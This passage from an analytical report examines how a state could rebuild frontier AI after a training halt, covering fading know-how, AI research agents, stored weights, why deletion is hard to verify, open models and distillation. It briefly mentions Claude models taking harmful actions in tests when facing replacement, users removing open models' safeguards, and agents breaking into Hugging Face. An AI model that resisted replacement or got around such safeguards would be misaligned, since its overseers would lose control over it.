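Most machine-learning researchers now publish their code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to check whether 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference came with code and trained weights. About 77% came with code, and 33% also came with weights. People can often reproduce published work even without the code. One earlier effort did so for 162 of 255 papers. Frontier companies release much less about their largest runs, so these figures probably overstate how much a state could learn about those runs.

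The nanoGPT speedrun is an example of skill being recorded as code. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as they can, and each record comes with the changed code and a description. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented during the contest by a factor of 1.6. So most of the speedup came from applying what was already public. Muon, an optimizer invented during the contest, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

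METR warns that results at this scale may not carry over to models a thousand times larger. The contest also shows that people can have all the code and still misunderstand it. For months, one setting had no effect in the compiled program, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Station found the bug. This is a little like Fogbank, which depended on an impurity nobody knew about. But a saved program preserves its unintended features as well as its intended ones, at least while the old chips and software libraries are available.

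Two new companies, xAI and DeepSeek, also caught up in less than two years, including the time to hire people and obtain or build computing clusters. Both started in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1-405B in December 2024, and in February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Scher's data to pass 45 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

However, both had advantages from the start. xAI's founders included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of AI chips. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a rich organisation would need if it could hire people with recent experience. A state that left an agreement after ten years would have to rely on people whose experience was ten years old.

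### How quickly it would fade

Know-how is lost at different speeds as people leave, teams break up, and skills tied to particular chips become obsolete. Suppose a training run depends on ten specialists, each with a 15% chance of leaving the field in any year. The chance that all ten remain after one year is only 20%, but the chance that at least one remains after ten years is 89%. The team would therefore break up long before its last member left the field. Rebuilding it would mean finding former members, some of them out of practice, and having them teach others.

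In normal times, researchers who leave a company but stay in the field spread their know-how to new places. For example, two researchers who co-wrote the first Llama paper helped found Mistral, a French company that released its own model within months. During a halt, people who left would have no other frontier run to join, so more of them would presumably end up in unrelated work.

Chip-specific skill goes out of date even without a halt, because engineers have to learn each new generation of chips. A halt makes this worse only if people stop writing training software for new chips, as they might if factories switched to inference-only designs. Old programs may then be hard to run. Salunkhe and colleagues found that their cluster seldom matched the hardware and software used in papers only about a year old. A state could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping some old chips working, along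 with copies of their software.

How much know-how fades depends mostly on what the agreement permits. The entries in the table are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that inference continues and that developers may train models up to a compute threshold, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

| Skill | Kept alive by permitted work | Likely to fade |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips running | Finding and replacing faulty chips in inference clusters | Recovering one job spread over 100,000 chips |
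| Curing unstable training | Practice on permitted runs | Faults that appear only in larger models |
| Choosing settings | Predicting results from one permitted size to the next | Knowing where those predictions fail above the threshold |
| Mixing data | Most of the work | Knowing how the best mix changes with scale |
| Building reinforcement-learning environments | Writing tasks and testing graders on existing models | Experience of very long training on them |

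The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a run of about a month on 1,000 chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, that run would stop about once every two days, compared with every half hour on 100,000 chips. Engineers would keep practising all five skills, but on an easier problem. Relearning how to manage larger runs would probably take months, given how quickly xAI and DeepSeek caught up. If the agreement banned all training, engineers would have little chance to practise the middle three skills and could lose much more know-how.

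### AI systems as a store of know-how

A stored model contains much of what people had published about training before the halt, and it can write and debug code. Its knowledge doesn't fade over time as a retired engineer's does. Researchers have tested how well such models can apply this knowledge.

In early 2025, AI agents were not very good at reproducing known improvements in model training. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for one nanoGPT speedrun record and had them try to match the next. The best agent recovered about 46% of the speedup when given pseudocode, a written description and a short paper on the improvement. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. When the best agent had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

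Newer models do much better on a related task. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models, without internet access, try to reduce the number of training steps that a 124-million-weight model needs to reach a fixed loss. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. These scores aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the agents were reducing training steps rather than training time and had no hints about particular records.

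None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. METR treats prior knowledge of published methods as contamination, because it makes an agent look more inventive than it is. But the agents arrived at good training methods without looking anything up, so the same knowledge is useful to a state rebuilding an old model.

The better models also seemed to have some of the practical skill that people learn from experience. They repeated experiments with borderline results, and they retested old ideas whenever the rest of the recipe changed. Weaker models gave up on good ideas because of bugs they had introduced.

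But each of these experiments used very little compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, or about ten minutes per run on eight chips. A frontier run takes months on 100,000 chips, so an agent could not learn by repeating it thousands of times.

Results are more mixed when agents are tested on whole papers. *PaperBench* asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 from scratch, with partial credit for each step. The best agent scored 21% in the original tests. Alibaba now reports a score of 93 for its Qwen3.8-Max model, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*. That score is self-reported, and newer models may have seen the papers and their code in training.

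Agents score much lower when they have to obtain the published result. Salunkhe and colleagues had four agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. The strongest agent succeeded on 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Another agent reached 15% on the papers without code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their compute budget on average, so a shortage of chips was rarely the problem. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest frontier models. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% partial credit on *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a similar test across several sciences, but passed the threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks.

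### Where agents still fail

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a harder kind of work. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credit for chips. The researchers who had written the submissions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

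The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers, and people had to fix only one software bug. But reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to five causes:

- **Poor judgement of what counts as good research.** The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.
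- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Failure to start again.** Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day, although its own reviews never once recommended acceptance.
- **Poor use of resources.** One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.
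- **Forgotten instructions.** Both final papers exceeded the page limit.

A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. The evidence is still thin, because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

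Repeating a recorded training run takes less originality than writing a new paper, so these results probably understate how useful agents would be to a rebuilding state. Agents could likely do much of the engineering. Their failure to start again is more worrying, because a team whose run is going badly has to decide whether to continue, return to an earlier saved copy of the model or abandon the run. A wrong decision could waste weeks of computing on 100,000 chips.

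A state may also be unable to get this help from a model it doesn't control. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### A timed test

The most direct way to settle the question would be to time new teams as they repeat a past large run. An OLMo model would be a good choice, because its data, code, weights and training logs are public. Some teams would be made up of people who had led large runs, and others of engineers who had only operated inference clusters or trained small models. Half of the inexperienced teams would get help from AI agents. The organisers could also vary the records each team received, from the model's paper alone to the full logs, and count the chip-hours lost in failed attempts.

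At the price used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million. Giving twelve teams enough compute for two attempts each would cost about $50 million, plus salaries. A thousand chips fail too rarely to test recovery at frontier scale, but the organisers could switch machines off at random to imitate the failure rate of a 100,000-chip cluster. The test would still miss faults that arise only in larger models.

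To measure forgetting itself, the organisers would have to bring the experienced teams back after at least two years without training work. If those teams needed only a few extra weeks, lost know-how would add little to reconstitution time, but an extra year would be three times as long as Finke's four-month notice period.

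## Stored weights, open releases and published research

Know-how may fade during a halt, but a state that has kept a model's weights can run the model without knowing how to train it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. If the agreement had only taken the model out of use, stored weights would save nearly all the work of rebuilding it. Without them, training even the modest 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example would take five weeks on 5,000 chips and cost about $12 million, not counting failed attempts.

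Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few for inference. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would hold a one-terabyte model and 16 would leave some memory for the computation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues can leave clusters of that size unmonitored because it lets people keep using existing models. An agreement that ended their use would have to track much smaller groups of chips, which Barnett expects to be far harder than restricting training.

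Old weights help less if the state wants a stronger model. Suppose the old model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the new one needs 10²⁷. Even if every past operation counted towards the new model, the state would save only a tenth of the compute. In practice it would probably save less, because a larger network needs weights that the old file doesn't contain. The state would save more by keeping the old network and improving it through post-training, which has usually needed far less compute than pretraining. It would skip pretraining but still have to write new tasks, build graders and run the new training. It could also use the old model to help train a different one.

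A stored file of a given size also saves more computing than it used to, because developers now train models on more data per weight. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training data per active weight (a weight the model uses for each token) has grown 3.1-fold a year in open models since 2022.

With stored weights, a developer could quickly regain the old frontier from the first day of an agreement, but no faster in the tenth year than on the first day. The advantage over training from scratch may even shrink, because better methods make it cheaper to train an equally good model.

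### Why deletion is hard to prove

A developer can delete a weights file in seconds but can't easily show that no copy remains. Ordinary training produces many copies, because the weights sit on different chips at once and engineers regularly save copies, called checkpoints, to return to after a failure. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as useful as the finished model. After training, the developer makes more copies to test the model and serve it to users.

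Inspectors who find no copy of a model's weights in one data centre cannot rule out copies elsewhere. When a state gives up missiles, inspectors can watch workers cut one apart, and the state would need a factory to replace it. Watching workers erase a drive is less convincing, because weights are easy to copy and another copy may exist.

Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof records of the whole training run would prove that the weights had been deleted, because weights might have left the hardware in ways the records did not capture. The developer could also keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could. An honest government could therefore delete everything and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

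The verification methods proposed so far mostly try to stop weights from spreading. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, along with close monitoring of the site. Secure hardware could also confirm that a developer runs the same model that inspectors test. However, Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, and they list protecting weights among the projects that must start early. These methods could work for models trained after inspectors arrive, but they can't account for copies made earlier.

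For older copies, inspectors would have to rely mainly on what people tell them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. How well they work probably depends on how many people know about the hidden copy. If 20 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is under 2%. If only three people know, the chance is about 55%. More people would have to know once the state began using the model, so inspectors would be more likely to discover its use than its storage.

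Barnett concludes that governments should not rely on deletion. If a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, he wants governments to monitor the developer's inference and watch for weights leaving, even if the developer says it has deleted the model. The weights could still have left before the monitoring began. He thinks it would be far less costly never to train such a model.

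### Companies that keep old models

Some developers have reasons unrelated to rebuilding for keeping model weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". Storing one terabyte costs about $20 a month at typical cloud prices.

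Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of its old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement. Most speculatively, the models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company also wanted to be able to make past models available again.

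Keeping a model in service costs much more than storing its weights. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the cost of service grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, 22 months after its release, but kept it available to paying users because many of them and many researchers found it compelling.

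In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi said these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. He was comparing what companies have promised, and others may well keep their old weights without promising to. Storage is so cheap that routinely destroying them would be surprising.

An agreement that required deleting weights would conflict with Anthropic's promise, though a law would presumably override it. The promise also doesn't specify what happens to the weights if the company closes, which a long halt makes more likely. Creditors might then want to sell the weights, so governments might need to decide in advance who takes custody of them.

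### Court-style orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models they built on unlawfully gathered data. This remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop a company from profiting from such data or from any algorithm built with it, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected data on Facebook users. Later cases involved a weight-loss app for children, an education company and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. CyberScoop reports another against Amazon's Ring, which makes home security cameras.

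The best-documented case concerns Everalbum, a company that trained face recognition models on pictures from its photo-storage app. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information, and required it to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand more reports and records with ten days' notice and interview any employee who agreed to talk. The order did not provide for a technical search of the company's storage, and it let the company keep material it needed for other legal obligations, such as pending litigation.

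Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision, said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the FTC made the order final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Paravision's compliance report covers the deletion in one sentence, which says that the company submitted the required statements on time. The report is better evidence that Paravision claimed, under threat of prosecution, to have destroyed the algorithms than that it did so, although Mintz treats it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

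Outsiders usually see even less. The World Privacy Forum says in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* that it had spent years asking the FTC to publish compliance reports. The FTC agreed to do so for Everalbum, but the public otherwise has to request them under freedom of information law.

The case also shows that a company may lose little when it deletes a model. Paravision reported that it still sold face recognition technology that ranked among the best in the world in US government tests. It said it had trained the technology only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe. The company had kept its engineers and found other data, so it could offer the same kind of product without the deleted models. Face recognition models are much cheaper to train than frontier language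 models, so a state that deleted frontier models could not expect to recover as easily.

Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models it trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from those models survive.

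The only evidence for any of these deletions is the companies' word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the same kind of sworn statement in the weight-loss case. The threat of perjury charges may well be enough for a company whose managers can be brought before an American court. It would do little to reassure the American or Chinese government about a file held by the other.

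### What anyone can already download

Open-weight models are practically impossible to delete once many people have downloaded them. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. That figure surely includes many repeat downloads by automated systems, but even a thousand independent copies would be too many to recall. Barnett thinks authorities might still intervene if a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, though it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had passed them on.

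These models are now fairly capable. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. That is slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2. Each score is uncertain by several points.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's revenue. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had also turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

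Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the version before K2.6, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost six times the draft treaty's limit. The draft would stop anyone from repeating that run, but anyone with enough chips could download the model and run it. A state would therefore gain nothing by leaving the agreement to recover that level of capability. The only capabilities worth recovering would be those of the best closed models that the best open ones lack.

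### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the machine-learning test WeirdML, uses results from 17 tests. For each score, usually at intervals of five percentage points, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 became the first open model to reach them in January 2025, 4.3 months later. The gap is now four to six months on public tests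 and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

The larger figure may be more accurate for everyday work. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and closed companies probably get more feedback from paying customers. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models in ways that slightly reduce their performance.

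The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and about as well on longer ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

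A short lag between open and closed models can hide a large difference in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points by then.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | General capability | 3 |
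| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, far longer than any lag in the table. In the analysis of 17 tests, the gap was narrowest in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI finds that the gap in cyber capabilities has shrunk; it was six to ten months for earlier models.

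### The open frontier as a floor

If every company destroyed its closed models under an agreement signed today, the world would lose roughly three to ten months of progress, because the best open models would remain and no limit on training could remove them. That loss is fairly small compared with a ten-year halt.

The months before open models catch up with closed ones can still matter. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If an agreement took effect before any open model matched such a jump, governments would have a chance of keeping the new capability out of general use. An agreement six months later might be too late. The minimum capability that remains available after a halt therefore depends on the date of the agreement and on what developers release before it.

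Governments currently do little to control those releases. The White House has a voluntary programme that reviews frontier models for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it doesn't cover open models so far. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. This would also weaken Scher and Thiergart's idea of training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an agreement, since anyone with the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

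Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders such as hospitals.

A limit on chips could make stored weights less useful. A government that closed its large data centres would still have the weights, but could run far fewer copies of the model for its army, its researchers or its economy. Smaller models are harder to restrict in this way. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less. On the day of an agreement, home computers could therefore probably run a model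 close to the previous year's best.

### What papers and code let a newcomer skip

A newcomer with no weights can still use published papers to skip much of the original research behind modern AI. Two published methods, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, together cut the compute needed for a 2023 model about 1,300-fold, if Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right.

Readers of published research also avoid many failed experiments. Since experiments seem to use far more of a leading company's compute than final training runs do, a newcomer with a complete recipe could in principle avoid using most of that compute. The actual saving is smaller, because some of those experiments were for later models and leading companies don't publish complete recipes for their best models. Papers also tend to leave out failed approaches, so a newcomer may repeat some of them.

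Open-weight releases fill in some of the missing detail. The code that runs a model has to specify the number of layers and how they connect, so a developer that releases working weights also reveals the design. The developer can still withhold the training data, the order in which it was used and the reinforcement learning tasks. The OLMo releases include most of this information, but OLMo models are not frontier models.

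Leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and training data mixture. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders now struggle to estimate the training compute of closed models. Epoch AI's data include estimates for open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which were released at about the same time. This is only weak evidence of secrecy, since some recent open models also lack estimates.

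Companies seem to withhold information that would help their competitors, but that isn't always the information that would most weaken an agreement. According to Barnett, frontier companies still publish research on distributed training, which could make a compute threshold harder to enforce.

This secrecy favours states that have a frontier company, whose engineers and code hold the unpublished methods. A halt would give other states time to study the public record, including what Chinese developers have published about their open models, but they would not learn from it what the leading companies had left out.

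### Whether release is really irreversible

Barnett's view that a release is almost impossible to reverse is probably right about the files. Drives fail, but thousands of people hold copies of popular models and only one of them has to copy the file to a new drive in time. A secret copy is less safe, because its owner has to maintain it without help and may not discover damage until they need the file.

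Stored weights are useful only with hardware that can run them. Because weights are numbers, engineers can usually adapt a model to new chips if those chips are programmable. Under the hardwired pause, however, factories might make only chips that run approved models. As older chips wore out, fewer machines could run an unapproved model, even if someone still had its weights. This could eventually undo the effect of releasing the weights, but it would take many years. It would work better for models that need a dozen data-centre chips than for those that fit on a gaming computer.

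Old models also lose value when better ones replace them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, about 22 points below Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. A stolen copy of the original GPT-4 would now be worth very little to a state. But it lost that value through three years of rapid progress, which a halt is meant to stop. If nobody may train a better model, the best model on the day of the agreement would not lose value in this way.

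For some uses, any model above a certain level is good enough. A commenter on the analysis of 17 tests has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a small open model for programming, because it automates routine work while forcing the user to understand the code. A stored model's knowledge of events and software becomes dated, but users can give it newer documents. The Firefox attacks relied on newly published fixes, so a model capable of such attacks could remain dangerous for as long as people keep patching software, unless defenders deliver the patches faster.

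How long closed weights would stay worth hiding depends on what the agreement lets others train. Suppose the hidden model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms kept improving at the pre-halt rate, legal models would match the hidden one in about four years, and it would then give its owner no advantage. If research effort stayed level, the model of research described earlier implies a wait of 16 to 90 years. Hidden weights would therefore be most valuable under an agreement that had succeeded in slowing research, because a state would have no other quick way back to the old frontier.

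## Rebuilding from small permitted models by distillation

A state that has lost the weights of its best model may still have weaker models, or have access to somebody else's strong model as a service. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can cheaply restore much of a lost capability if a strong teacher survives. If only small models are left, the state has to rely on bootstrapping, or using a permitted model to help build a stronger one, which is much harder.

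### How distillation works

The developer starts with a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The teacher answers them, and the developer usually throws out answers that are wrong or badly written. A training program then goes through the remaining text one token at a time and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v, t) × ln q(v, t)

Here p(v, t) is the probability the teacher assigns to token v at position t, and q(v, t) is the student's probability for the same token at that position. The loss is lowest when q(v, t) equals p(v, t) for every token and position.

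A developer that runs the teacher on its own chips can record all of these probabilities. If the teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, gives 90% to "Canberra" and 8% to "Sydney", the student learns both the answer and which mistake is plausible. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) cites a proof that a student can learn from fewer examples with a teacher than with raw labels alone. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the teacher's text. In that case p is 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for all others, and the formula becomes the ordinary pretraining loss, applied to the teacher's text.

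Distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch because the teacher has already been trained and the student has usually been pretrained. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that if a developer has to train a teacher to produce a single student, it would do better to spend the compute on training the student directly.

### When a strong teacher survives

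*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example of distillation. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 training samples, most of them reasoning problems with worked solutions from R1, and trained six existing models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics exam for American high-school students, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

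| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student scored within about seven points of R1, a teacher 20 times its size, on AIME. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. After more than 10,000 training steps, that version scored 47.0% on AIME, so distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

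If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, training the 32-billion-weight student on them twice would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost about $3,000 at the prices used earlier. Pretraining that student on roughly 18 trillion tokens took over 2,000 times as much compute.

Even 800,000 examples may be far more than necessary. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. They trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on a Google model's reasoning about those 1,000 questions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The student's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when a simple program extended its reasoning whenever it would have stopped early. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53% and used over 50 times as many chip-hours. The exam has only 30 problems, so the rise from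 27% to 57% is nine more correct answers, but the student also improved on MATH-500 and on a test of graduate-level science.

More recent results are mixed. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports on a three-billion-weight Llama model trained on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained only on questions and answers. On the harder MATH test it reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone. The GSM8K gain probably overstates how much arithmetic ability the training added. Meta reported about 78% for its own post-trained version of the same model, so the model probably had much of the ability beforehand but did not present its answers in the right form.

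The strongest teacher isn't always the best one. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) summarises studies in which students learned most from teachers that suited the task, regardless of the teachers' general benchmark scores. In those studies, a very large gap between teacher and student made the student worse. A small permitted model might therefore learn more from a medium-sized model than from the old frontier model.

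Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, which probably makes distillation look more powerful than it is in general. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their training-efficiency analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

A state that has the teacher's weights and enough chips can run the teacher itself, so it has little need for distillation. Distillation matters more to a state that has too few chips to serve a large model widely, or that uses a foreign model whose owner could switch it off when the agreement fails.

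### Disputes over copying commercial models

American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

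Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It says the Alibaba exchanges helped train three generations of Qwen models. If that is right, Alibaba collected almost 190 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek had examples for its R1 students. Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered.

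OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February. It said Chinese companies had moved from collecting models' reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot specifically, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI believes a core group was associated with Moonshot but is unsure whether everyone involved belonged to it.

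Business Today says these requests may have helped Moonshot train Kimi K3. Most of them probably came too late, because the requests began on 1 July and grew later in the month, and Moonshot released the model on 16 July. Earlier distillation could still have contributed.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). When several US agencies issued a joint advisory in September, the ministry called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen 2026) quotes several researchers outside government who were also unconvinced, citing a lack of evidence.

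The evidence that distillation is common is stronger than the evidence that it explains any particular model's performance. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers and companies using American models to produce training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. According to the same article, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks but lags far behind in cyber capabilities and mathematics, which could be a sign of distillation. It could equally mean that Moonshot concentrated on popular benchmarks.

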